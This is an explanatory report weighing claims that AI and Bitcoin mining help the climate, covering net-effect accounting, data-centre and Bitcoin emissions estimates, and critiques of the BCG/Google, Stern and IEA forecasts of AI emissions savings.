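# Can AI and cryptocurrency help mitigate climate change? The claims and the evidence

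## What a claim of climate benefit has to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency both run on computers that use a great deal of electricity. AI models run mostly in data centres, large buildings full of servers. Cryptocurrencies are digital money whose accounts are shared by a network of computers instead of being kept by a bank. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized country. Coal and gas plants supply much of this power, so both technologies add to greenhouse gas emissions. Defenders of each technology think it prevents more emissions than it causes, or soon could. Whether they are right depends on the total of several effects on emissions, and most public claims count only one or two of them.

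### Two families of claim

The claim for AI is that it makes other activities cleaner. According to *AI and climate change* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, software can run a building's heating and air conditioning on around 10% less energy, and better routes and driving habits can cut vehicles' energy use by 5–10%. Software can also improve the fuel mix in cement making, keep gas-fired power plants closer to their best operating point, and find methane leaks in satellite data so that oil and gas companies repair them sooner. Forecasts of the possible combined savings reach more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. Microsoft's chief sustainability officer went further, writing that no large-scale shift to carbon-free energy will happen without the advances AI promises. *The environmental impact of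 ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) quotes this claim and notes that Microsoft's own emissions rose 23.4% between 2020 and 2024, while Google's rose 54% between 2019 and 2024.

"AI" here covers two different kinds of technology. Most of the IEA's mechanisms use narrow machine learning, meaning models that do one task, such as forecasting wind or spotting methane. The surge in demand since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is largely for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, video or code. The benefits of a good wind forecast are therefore little help in judging whether a video generator is worth its electricity.

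The claim for cryptocurrency is mostly about Bitcoin mining, the energy-intensive process that adds new payments to Bitcoin's records. Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023) list its proponents' arguments. Miners can switch off when a grid runs short of power, usually for payment, an arrangement called demand response. They can support the growth of wind and solar power by buying it. They can also run on waste gas from oil wells, help pay for sealing abandoned wells that leak methane, and put the heat from their machines to use. Paradigm's *Green Mining, Stable Grids* (2026) defends mining along these lines and accuses the press of repeating critics' figures without checking them. Paradigm invests in cryptocurrency, so it has a financial interest in the answer. A separate group of projects trades carbon credits on a blockchain, the type of shared ledger cryptocurrencies use. A carbon credit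 is a tradable certificate for one tonne of greenhouse gas that someone claims to have avoided or removed. Backers hope that an open ledger will improve the market.

### From a saving to a net effect

A technology's *footprint* is the emissions from running it and making its hardware. A chatbot's footprint includes emissions from the power plants that supply its servers and the factory that made the chips. *Avoided emissions* are emissions that would have occurred without the technology but did not occur with it. If software finds a shorter route for a delivery van, the avoided emissions are the exhaust the van would have produced over the extra distance. Both are usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts methane and other gases on one scale with CO2 according to how much they warm the planet over a chosen period.

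A footprint is measurable in principle, but avoided emissions have to be estimated because they never occurred. The estimate depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the technology. For the van, that is the route the driver would have taken with an ordinary map. *Additionality* is the condition that the reduction would not have happened anyway. A wind farm that already had its permits and financing when a Bitcoin miner signed up as a customer fails this condition, even if the miner's electricity is clean.

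Several parties often contribute to a reduction, and *attribution* is the share credited to each. If a factory installs new boilers and new control software in the same month and its gas use falls by a tenth, the boiler maker and the software company cannot both take credit for the whole reduction.

Two further effects reduce the net saving. A *rebound effect* is the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper or easier, such as when people switch from buses and trains to self-driving cars for convenience. *Enabled emissions* are emissions that a technology makes possible elsewhere, for example by helping an oil company find and extract oil that is then burned.

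Put together, these give the quantity that matters:

net effect = additional avoided emissions after rebound − footprint − enabled emissions

A positive number means that the climate is better off with the technology than without it.

In this example with invented numbers, an office building installs an AI controller for its heating and cooling. In a year the controller saves 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, and the vendor announces a saving of 40 tonnes. But the owner had already planned to replace the old thermostats, which would have saved half of that, so the controller's own saving is 20 tonnes. Because cooling now costs less, the tenants keep the building cooler in summer, and this 20% rebound cancels 4 tonnes. The servers and sensors behind the controller emit 1 tonne. There are no enabled emissions, so the net saving is 15 tonnes.

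In symbols, with S for the electricity saved, e for emissions per unit of electricity, a for the additional share, r for the rebound, F for the footprint and E for enabled emissions:

N = S × e × a × (1 − r) − F − E = 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 − 0 = 15

Of the 25 tonnes subtracted from the announced saving, 24 are due to the counterfactual and the rebound. Only one is due to the computer's own footprint, which gets most of the attention in public argument. A critic who attacked this vendor over its servers' electricity use would therefore miss most of the overstatement. These numbers are invented, and others would give a different split. A large generative model doing the same job might have a footprint big enough to cancel the entire saving.

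The formula leaves out attribution because dividing the credit does not change the size of the benefit. Attribution matters when claims are added together. If the vendor, the building's owner and the firm that installed the sensors each report the same 15 tonnes, their claims add up to 45 tonnes.

### Which power plant responds

The figure of 0.4 tonnes per MWh depends on a choice between average and marginal emissions. *Average emissions* are what a grid emits per unit of electricity across all of its power plants. *Marginal emissions* come only from the plants that respond to a change in demand. On a night when nuclear plants and wind turbines supply most of a region's electricity, the average is low. But if a gas plant raises its output when somebody plugs in another rack of servers, the marginal emissions are those of the gas plant.

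*Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) covers sending AI requests to data centres where the power is cleaner at that moment. It states that marginal rates are the correct basis for any decision that changes or moves demand, and that average rates misstate the result. *Ichnos+* (2026), on the footprint of scientific computing, accepts that marginal rates are better in theory for judging shifts in demand. However, average rates are easier to obtain, and emissions accounts normally use them.

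Two studies of Bitcoin mining in the United States show how much the result can depend on whether researchers use grid averages or identify the plants that respond to the mines' demand. Stoll and colleagues applied average grid emission rates to 13 publicly listed mining companies and found that they emitted 397 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, close to the national average of 387. Nationally, about 40% of electricity came from renewables and nuclear power and about 60% from fossil fuels. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *The Environmental Burden of the United States’ Bitcoin Mining Boom*, instead located the 34 largest mines and identified the power plants that responded to them. Between mid-2022 and mid-2023, those mines used 32.3 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity, 85% of it from fossil fuels.

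The two studies cover different sets of mines, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap between 60% and 85%. Still, the direction of the gap is what one would expect, because wind, solar and nuclear plants mostly run whenever they can, and fossil plants provide much of the increase or decrease in output.

In the building example, suppose that the power plant that reduces its output when the controller saves power emits only 0.1 tonnes per MWh. The vendor's figure falls from 40 tonnes to 10, and the net effect falls from 15 tonnes to 3. A dirtier plant would instead increase the net effect. Only existing plants can respond to a change in demand over an afternoon, but over a decade the response also includes the plants that companies decide to build or close. Much of the dispute about Bitcoin and clean power is about that slower response.

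### Three levels at which AI affects emissions

Looking systematically beyond the footprint owes much to a framework that Kaack and colleagues proposed in 2022, which sorts AI's effects on emissions into three levels. The first is computing, which covers the electricity for training and running models and the life cycle of the hardware. The second is the immediate effects of particular applications, such as the building controller or software that raises an oil field's output. The third is system-wide change, which covers rebound, new habits, and shifts in what people buy and how institutions behave. In the net-effect formula, the footprint comes from computing, the avoided emissions and most of the enabled emissions come from applications, and how much of the saving lasts depends on system-wide change.

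Research has not spread itself evenly over these levels. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, of which 523 dealt with the environment. Of the environmental studies, 58% looked at applications and only 11% at systemic effects. The reviewers also coded whether each study's overall message about AI was positive, neutral or negative:

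| Environmental studies | Share with a positive message |
|---|---|
| All | 82% |
| Application level | 92% |
| Computing level | 69% |
| System level | 53% |

The 82% describes what researchers chose to study more than it shows whether AI helps the environment. As Luna Carmeno and colleagues point out, application studies tend to concern tools built to improve environmental performance, such as smart grids, and papers about such tools rarely conclude that they made things worse. The coding also records the balance of each paper's message and doesn't measure tonnes of emissions. The main search stopped at the end of 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI agents.

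Researchers have studied system-wide change the least of the three levels, and their papers on it are the least likely to report positive results. A few have begun to fill this gap. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes all three levels in a model of the whole economy.

### What data centres emit now

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to a 2026 IEA report. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%. It projects that their emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of global electricity-sector emissions that year.

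These footprints are incomplete. In its 2025 analysis, the IEA estimated that generating the electricity data centres bought in 2024 emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.5% of all CO2 from burning fuel. This excludes emissions from their backup generators and from manufacturing chips and servers.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Data centres also store photographs, stream films and run payrolls, and the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao notes in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that operators' environmental reports do not separate AI from the rest. Any figure for AI therefore has to be approximated from the performance of whole data centres. Rottenberg and colleagues cite further reasons from the IEA: the line between AI tasks and other tasks is blurring, there is little data on how much energy each kind uses, and researchers define AI differently.

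De Vries-Gao's own estimates show how uncertain the figures are. *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), VU Amsterdam's announcement of the research, puts AI at 15–20% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Io Dodds reported in *AI data centers may have created as much pollution as New York* that the estimate for emissions from AI's electricity in 2025 runs from 33 to 80 million tonnes of CO2. That range is about 18% to 44% of the IEA's figure of 180 million tonnes for all data centres in 2024.

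The future share is even harder to estimate, because efficiency and demand are both rising. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. But people are also using AI for more demanding tasks, such as generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency, and electricity use in data centres that specialise in AI rose 50% in 2025.

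### Why Bitcoin uses so much electricity

Bitcoin uses electricity to decide who can add to its record of payments. The record is a chain of blocks, each a batch of transactions, and about every ten minutes one participant earns the right to add the next block. The network cannot choose that participant by vote, because anyone can join and one person can pose as many. Instead it uses a contest that is expensive to enter, called *proof of work*, in which computers compete by using electricity to perform calculations.

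A miner's machine takes a proposed block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs both through a function whose output looks like a random number. If the output is below a target, the miner wins. If not, the machine changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Specialised machines do this trillions of times a second. No known method is faster than guessing, but anyone can check a winning answer at once. To rewrite old payments, an attacker would have to redo the work for the block that contains them and every later block, working faster than all the honest miners combined.

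The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) explains the two rules that make this contest consume electricity steadily. The first is the difficulty adjustment. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the target so that a block still takes ten minutes on average. If miners double their computing power, the puzzle becomes twice as hard. The second rule gives the winner of each block a fixed number of new bitcoins. This reward was 50 bitcoins at the launch in 2009 and halves every 210,000 blocks, most recently to 3.125 in April 2024. The winner also receives fees from users, but *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) puts them at only about 0.04 bitcoin per block.

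The Bitcoin network pays out about 450 new bitcoins a day whether a thousand machines are running or ten million. A new machine takes a share of that reward from the others without increasing the number of bitcoins produced or payments processed. Miners keep adding machines as long as their share pays for the electricity, so the price of bitcoin largely determines how much electricity the network uses.

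At the bitcoin price of $93,390 at the end of 2024, a year of block rewards was worth about $15 billion. That would buy roughly 340 TWh of electricity at $45 per MWh, the median price reported by miners in the Cambridge survey. This is an upper limit, since miners must also pay for machines, buildings and staff. The limit would double if the bitcoin price doubled, and the next halving of block rewards will cut it in half unless the price rises enough to compensate.

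Better hardware does not solve this problem. Cambridge estimates that in the year to June 2024, the energy efficiency of the network's machines improved by 24% while its electricity use rose by 17%. This is a clear rebound effect. When each guess costs less, miners can afford more, and the difficulty adjustment then raises the number of guesses needed to mine a block.

### What Bitcoin emits

Cambridge's 2025 report surveyed 49 mining firms with 48% of the Bitcoin network's computing power. It put Bitcoin's electricity use at 138 TWh a year as of June 2024, with emissions of 39.8 million tonnes of CO2e. *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (The Energy Mag, 2026) covers a talk in which the report's lead researcher, Alexander Neumueller, estimated that by December 2025 the network was using about 190 TWh a year and emitting 48 million tonnes. Low-carbon sources supplied 59.4%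 of the surveyed miners' power, up from 52.4%.

These figures are preliminary and depend on which firms choose to answer. The new survey included more miners in countries with plenty of hydropower, such as Ethiopia, so part of the greener energy mix may reflect who answered. However, Ethiopia has also become a new place to mine.

Critics estimate much higher emissions. Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, which de Vries-Gao runs, put Bitcoin's electricity use at 167.55 TWh and its emissions at 93.45 million tonnes of CO2 in early 2024. Its electricity estimate is only about 20% higher than Cambridge's for June of that year, but its emissions estimate is more than twice as high, mainly because Digiconomist and Cambridge disagree about where the electricity comes from. Dividing emissions by electricity gives about 560 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for Digiconomist and about 290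 for Cambridge.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that the live Bitcoin emissions index on its website still uses a power mix from January 2022 and probably overstates emissions by about 43%. Someone who cites "Cambridge" for Bitcoin's emissions could therefore mean the index's figure or the centre's lower estimate.

Digiconomist also gave a figure of 1,018 kilowatt-hours for a single Bitcoin transaction, about what an American household uses in 35 days. Paradigm calls comparisons of this kind severely flawed, and its objection is reasonable on this narrow point. The work behind a block is the same whether the block holds one payment or thousands, so an extra payment uses almost no additional electricity. Total electricity use is the figure that matters, and dividing it by the number of transactions gives little indication of how it would change if people made fewer of them.

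### How Ethereum left proof of work

Another large cryptocurrency, Ethereum, also ran on proof of work until September 2022, when its developers and users moved it to *proof of stake*. The people who maintain its ledger, called validators, now lock up a deposit in Ethereum's own currency. The software picks a validator at random to propose each new block, with better odds for larger deposits, and others vote on whether the block is valid. A validator who cheats can lose part of the deposit. Requiring deposits makes it expensive to join under a thousand fake identities, without making anyone use electricity on guesses as proof of work does.

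Carbon Simple's *Carbon Footprint of Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency* puts the resulting fall in energy use at 99.95%. Carbon Simple is an unsigned reference site and not a strong source by itself, but one would expect a fall of about that size when ordinary computers replace warehouses of machines that only run trial-and-error calculations.

This cut was real, and probably bigger than any that optimising mining hardware could have delivered. But it differs from a climate benefit in the sense of the two families of claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cryptocurrency emits 10 million tonnes a year and then cuts this by 99.95%, to 5,000 tonnes. Its net effect improves from minus 10 million tonnes to minus 5,000, but stays negative because it has avoided nobody else's emissions. The cut itself counts in full only if the old mining machines went idle instead of moving to other coins.

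The same goes for a more efficient AI chip, or a data centre that switches to cleaner power. Such changes can bring a technology's net effect on the climate close to zero. To have a net benefit, the technology has to reduce emissions outside its own machines below what they would have been without it.

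## The forecasts that AI will cut global emissions

The largest estimates of AI's climate benefit come from global forecasts. Google has told European policymakers that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates a possible saving of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035, from only three sectors of the economy. The IEA's figure for the same year is 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2. Any of these savings would be far larger than the roughly 0.18 billion tonnes emitted in powering the world's data centres in 2024.

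All three forecasts estimate how much AI could cut emissions if people adopted it widely and it worked as well as the forecasters assume. Nobody has measured cuts on this scale, so the forecasts' accuracy depends on their inputs, and very little evidence supports some of the most important ones.

### Where the 5–10% came from

Google's representatives have presented the 5–10% figure as a research finding about technology that already works, and pointed out that a cut of that size would equal the annual emissions of the European Union. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) traced Google's references to a 2021 article by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that sells AI projects to large companies.

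The original article supports Joshi's account. In *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, Degot, Duranton and colleagues write that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce overall emissions by 5–10%. They add that this would come to 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes if companies and governments applied AI to all emissions. The second figure is the first multiplied by the world total, which they put at about 53 billion tonnes:

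53 × 5% ≈ 2.6 and 53 × 10% = 5.3

That is the entire published calculation. Degot and colleagues do not state how many clients they had in mind, how the savings were measured, or what the clients would have done without AI. They also give no date for the 5–10%. Their next paragraph mentions 2030, but in an estimate of how much money companies could make.

The article describes two clients, and both cut their emissions by less than 5%. A steel producer cut its emissions by 3%, about 230,000 tonnes a year, with AI controls on its production processes. A "major European oil and gas company" cut its emissions by 1–1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Those figures imply that it started at about 350,000 tonnes a year, which is very little for a major oil company, so the percentage probably refers to one part of the business. Degot and colleagues explain that the steelmaker had already made its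 plants more efficient. They calculate that the steel industry as a whole could save 5–10%, which may be right, but they don't show the calculation.

The figure came to sound more impressive as BCG and Google repeated it. BCG's 2022 press release, *AI Is Essential for Solving the Climate Crisis*, gave the same percentages and tonnages but left out the phrase about clients. In November 2023 *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*, a joint BCG and Google report by Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, called the 2021 article a "study" and added the date 2030. A month later Google's chief sustainability officer and BCG's global chair, Brandt and Lesser (2023), argued in *Fortune* that policies to enable AI might be among the most effective climate actions available. Joshi lists *Fortune* among the places where the 5–10% figure appeared. By 2025 the figure had reached the academic literature. Stern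 and colleagues mention it alongside another estimate and describe both as products of economic modelling and surveys, but the 2021 article describes neither a model nor a survey behind the percentage.

Even if BCG's clients really did cut their emissions by 5–10%, that would not justify applying the same percentage to all 53 billion tonnes of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A company that hires consultants for an AI project usually has sensors, years of data, and machinery it can adjust from a control room. But much of the world's greenhouse gas comes from cattle, rice paddies, cleared forests, private cars and home boilers.

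Dannouni and colleagues also define AI very broadly in the 2023 report. They include "advanced analytics", meaning mathematical and statistical methods for finding patterns in data, and one of their examples is a system that adjusts a building's heating using sensors and weather forecasts. Such systems existed long before the current boom in data centres and don't depend on it.

Two other industry estimates from the same period have similar problems. In 2019 Microsoft and the consultancy PwC used an economic model of agriculture, energy, transport and water to estimate that AI could cut global emissions by 1.5–4% (1–2.5 billion tonnes) by 2030. Dannouni and colleagues quote only the 4%. They also cite a survey by Capgemini, another consultancy, in which companies already using AI for climate purposes reported that their own projects had cut emissions by 11.3–14.3%, depending on the sector.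 Companies whose projects had failed were probably less likely to be in the sample.

Stern and colleagues object that the Microsoft and BCG estimates were not peer reviewed, that their methods are only partly public, and that the organisations behind them sell AI. They intended their own paper to improve on those estimates.

### How Stern and colleagues built their estimate

Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics, best known for a 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Most of his coauthors work at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy. Stern and his coauthors looked at electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. For each sector, they compared two scenarios for 2035, one with extra help from AI and one without. The scenario without it assumes that governments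 carry out their announced climate pledges. This comparison is stricter than BCG's because it doesn't count reductions that those pledges would bring anyway.

In the model, AI reduces emissions either by making low-carbon products more popular, which increases their market share, or by getting more use out of each wind farm or car.

The first effect relies on *S-curves*. New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up, so a graph of their market share over time looks like a stretched letter S. Stern and colleagues drew a curve for each sector from the history of similar technologies. To place a product on its curve, they rated it on three conditions:

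- affordability, or its cost compared with the alternatives
- attractiveness, or how well it performs and how much people like it
- accessibility, or how easily people can get and use it

Each rating is one of five colours, from dark red (−2) through yellow (0) to dark green (+2). The model then combines the ratings into a maturity score:

maturity score = w₁ × affordability + w₂ × attractiveness + w₃ × accessibility

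The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ between sectors. An optimisation program produced a range of possible weights, and the researchers chose the set that gave the most weight to the condition experts considered most important. For power plants this was affordability, since investors care most about the cost of electricity. Each of the three conditions can have one of five colours, so there are 125 combinations, and each corresponds to a market share on the S-curve. The effect of AI on adoption is the market share for the ratings with AI minus the market share for the ratings without it.

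Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for a meat substitute are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for taste and 0.2 for availability. Without AI, the product is rather expensive (−1), tastes acceptable (0) and is easy to find in shops (+1), so its score is −0.3. On a typical S-curve, that might mean a market share of 7%. If AI improves the taste rating from 0 to +1, the score rises to 0 and the share to 12%. If AI also improves the price rating from −1 to +1, the score rises to 1 and the share to 50%.

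As the example shows, the result is sensitive to the ratings. On the steep part of an S-curve, moving one rating by a colour or two can change the market share by tens of percentage points. The model can estimate what happens to sales if AI makes a product cheaper and tastier, but it can't show that AI will do so, because that is one of its assumptions.

Their results for 2035 are:

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Saving (billion tonnes of CO2e a year) |
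|---|---|---|
| Power | Raises the load factor of wind and solar by up to 20% | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and, in the most ambitious scenario, as cheap as meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | Increases car sharing, makes electric cars cheaper and finds better sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

The total is 6–10% of current world emissions. This is close to BCG's range, but the two estimates have almost nothing else in common, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. The power sector and the meat and dairy sector account for 84–89% of the total, and the estimate for each depends on a single strong assumption.

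### Half the market for meat and dairy

Alternative proteins are substitutes for meat and dairy, made from plants, by fermentation, or from animal cells grown in tanks. Stern and colleagues expect them to have 8–14% of the market in 2035 without special help from AI. With AI, the share would rise to 18–33% in their "ambitious" scenario, with a corresponding emissions cut of 0.9–1.6 billion tonnes a year, and to 27–50% in their "highly ambitious" scenario, with a cut of 1.7–3.0 billion tonnes a year.

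Almost all of the difference between the low total of 3.2 billion tonnes and the high total of 5.4 billion comes from the meat and dairy sector. To reach the top of the range, substitutes would have to match the originals on price in every product category and then take half of the world's meat and dairy market by 2035.

Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help food scientists find ingredients with the right texture. But people would still have to build factories to make millions of tonnes of those ingredients, get them past food regulators and persuade consumers to eat them. If all that happened, AI would be one of many contributors to the reduction. The forecast attributes the whole difference between the scenarios to AI, which is generous.

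### A fifth more from every wind and solar farm

The 1.8 billion tonnes from the power sector come entirely from running wind and solar farms better. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have little effect on how many farms are built, because wind and solar power are already cheap and attractive to investors.

A wind farm's *load factor* is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Wind farms often have load factors of around 35%, which a 20% improvement would raise to 42%. If each extra megawatt-hour avoided half a tonne of CO2 from coal and gas plants, saving 1.8 billion tonnes would take about 3,600 TWh of extra clean electricity a year, more than seven times what all data centres used in 2025.

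It is hard to see where so much electricity would come from. The load factor depends mostly on the weather and the equipment, and better forecasts don't make the wind blow harder. They can reduce *curtailment*, which is when grid operators tell wind and solar farms to produce less because the grid cannot use or carry all of their power. But there is a limit to how much this can achieve. If operators curtail a share c of the available output, ending curtailment completely would raise the delivered output by

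c ÷ (1 − c)

For this to equal 20%, c must be one sixth, or about 17%. Some congested grids waste that much at times, but most large grids waste far less. Software can also turn wind turbines so that they disturb each other's wind less, or schedule repairs for calm days. These methods usually add a few percent at most, and solar farms have even less to gain from them.

Stern and colleagues cite the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research centre, for the 20%. Their reference list names no authors for the 2023 source and describes it as "Paper on WIND POWER Efficiency from AI", which reads more like a placeholder than a title and isn't enough to identify the paper. The description mentions only wind, but Stern and colleagues also apply the gain to solar power. A third of the high total and more than half of the low one therefore depend on a source that readers cannot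 easily check.

Earlier in the same paper, Stern and colleagues cite a different 20% figure, from a 2019 blog post by Elkin and Witherspoon. They write that DeepMind showed AI could improve the *economic value* of wind energy by 20%. The post concerned 700 megawatts of wind farms in the central United States that supplied Google. A neural network predicted their output 36 hours ahead, which let the operator commit to deliveries to the grid a day in advance. Scheduled deliveries are worth more to a grid than unscheduled ones, so the wind farms' power became about 20% more valuable, though the turbines did not generate 20% more of it. DeepMind compared its system with making no delivery commitments at all, and an ordinary weather forecast would presumably have captured some of the same gain.

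Both figures are 20%, perhaps by coincidence, but DeepMind's result does not support a 20% rise in output. In its 2025 analysis, the IEA estimated that if the same kind of software led to the use of 1% more renewable power, emissions would fall by about 120 million tonnes in 2035, one fifteenth of the saving in *Green and intelligent*.

### What the comparison with data centres leaves out

Stern and colleagues conclude that the savings would more than offset the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes they expect from powering data centres and AI. They estimated this footprint cautiously, using the world's average grid emissions and giving technology companies no credit for buying renewable power. The IEA projects about 0.35 billion tonnes for all data centres in 2035, which is below their range.

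The paper is less cautious about the benefits. It omits rebound effects and enabled emissions, which amounts to setting both r and E to zero in the net-effect formula. The omission matters a great deal for vehicles, because 0.4 billion of the projected 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes of savings comes from AI making shared cars more convenient. Some of the new passengers would otherwise have driven alone, but others would have taken a bus.

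Stern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest that rebound effects can also be positive, for example if someone uses energy freed up by AI to capture carbon, and conclude that counting positive effects would probably make the potential larger. By the same reasoning, counting negative effects would make it smaller, and they estimated neither. They also left out several possible benefits, including savings in other sectors and faster investment in clean technology, so their omissions could make the estimate too low as well as too high.

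The conclusion is less secure than the gap between the two ranges suggests. If AI raises the load factor of wind and solar by 5% instead of 20%, and the saving shrinks in proportion, it falls to 0.45 billion tonnes. With the lowest figures for food and vehicles, the total then drops from 3.2 to 1.85 billion tonnes. If AI also fails to change what people eat, 0.95 billion tonnes remain, which is well inside the paper's range for data centres. The savings might still exceed the footprint, particularly if the IEA's lower projection is right, but not by a large and reliable margin.

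Outsiders cannot easily test the paper's other assumptions. A technical annex explains the scoring, but Systemiq keeps the underlying data in controlled storage "due to reasons of sensitivity" and readers have to request them, even though the paper criticises BCG and Microsoft for not disclosing all of their methods. This restriction is a bigger problem than the paper's acknowledged help from Google. The acknowledgements thank Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the Google executive James Manyika for their comments, along with independent academics such as Lynn Kaack. A British public research council and two climate foundations funded the work, and the authors declare no competing interests.

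### The IEA's scenario and its warning

The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case takes the savings from existing uses of AI, such as better heating and cooling controls in buildings, and estimates the effect of spreading those uses through whole sectors. This would cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA as putting that cut at about 5% of total energy-related emissions. The estimate does not include scientific breakthroughs.

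According to the IEA, a cut of 1,400 million tonnes would be four times the emissions of all data centres in its main projection, and three times those in its fastest-growth scenario. Such comparisons have made the figure popular with defenders of AI, but it describes a scenario that the agency did not predict would happen. The IEA warned that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption, that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035, and that rebound effects could cancel the savings. The full report, *Energy and AI* (2025), labels this part of the analysis "exploratory".

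The number has not always appeared with the warning. Joshi quotes a speaker in an IEA video presentation who said that, under the right conditions, the potential savings would far outweigh the direct emissions, even with rebound effects. IEA authors took a more balanced view in the Italian energy outlet RiEnergia. They wrote that fears that AI would greatly worsen climate change and expectations that AI alone would solve the emissions problem were both overstated.

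The IEA thanks Google and Microsoft, among others, for contributing to the report, and employees of Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI reviewed drafts. So did oil companies, government officials and independent researchers, including Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who has often criticised the industry's energy use. Despite the technology companies' involvement, the IEA's estimate is the smallest of the three and comes with the plainest warning.

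A year later, Spencer and Singh (2026) used the same approach in the agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* but reported the result as energy instead of CO2. They estimate that known applications could save 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) a year by 2035, about as much energy as Indonesia uses now. That would be 3% of the roughly 450 exajoules that the world's consumers and businesses use each year. They call the saving substantial but small in context, and write that AI cannot replace ordinary policies for efficiency and clean technology.

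They found few signs that the energy sector was on track to achieve these savings. Most successes so far have been individual case studies. Some are fairly large. One AI platform, for example, manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, and can reduce demand by 2 gigawatts when the grid is under strain. But the sector as a whole is far from achieving similar results, and the obstacles are mostly mundane.

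In an IEA survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills among their staff as the greatest barrier. Others named limited knowledge of what AI could do for them, worries about data protection, and cost. Much of the equipment isn't connected either. About 43% of the world's electricity meters, but only 10–15% of its gas meters, are smart meters, which can send the detailed readings that AI systems need. Spencer and Singh add that regulators in many countries let electricity companies earn a fixed return on what they spend on physical equipment, so a company can make more money from a new power line than from software that gets more out of the old one.

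These obstacles cast particular doubt on the BCG and Google figure. Cutting global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 would require adoption across the economy within about four years, and the IEA describes a sector still running pilot projects. A 2035 target allows more time for adoption, and AI has improved so quickly that judgements about today's tools may not apply to later ones. More capable AI might even reduce the need for in-house digital skills, but the missing meters would still have to be installed, and regulators would still have to change how they pay electricity companies.

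### Joshi's audit of the evidence

Forecasts like the IEA's depend on examples of AI saving energy, and Joshi examined how well organisations support such examples. The audit covers eight sources that readers often encounter in arguments for AI's climate benefit: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, four publications by Microsoft or its staff, and Google's 2025 environmental report. In September and October 2025, Joshi collected all 154 written claims in them that some use of AI would reduce emissions, and separately counted 18 claims about adapting to climate change.

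Joshi recorded what kind of evidence each claim cited. Where a claim had several references, the strongest one counted.

| Strongest evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Corporate websites and reports | 29% |
| Published academic work | 26% |
| News media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished academic papers | 8% |

Joshi also recorded the type of AI involved in each claim. Only 4 of the 154 claims concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft publication. One was that a coding assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not a measured cut in emissions. The other 150 claims, or 97%, concerned different kinds of AI, mostly narrow machine learning. This matters for whether the benefits of one kind of AI can justify the footprint of another.

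The 97% depends partly on definitions. Joshi classed generative models with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as "traditional" AI. Another 17 claims were too vague to assign to a type. Joshi counted these as traditional too, because none appeared to involve consumer tools. If they were left out of that category, its share would be 86%, still a large majority. Spencer and Singh independently support this pattern. They report that many commercial AI products in the energy sector still use older methods, and that specialised models typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the big general-purpose ones.

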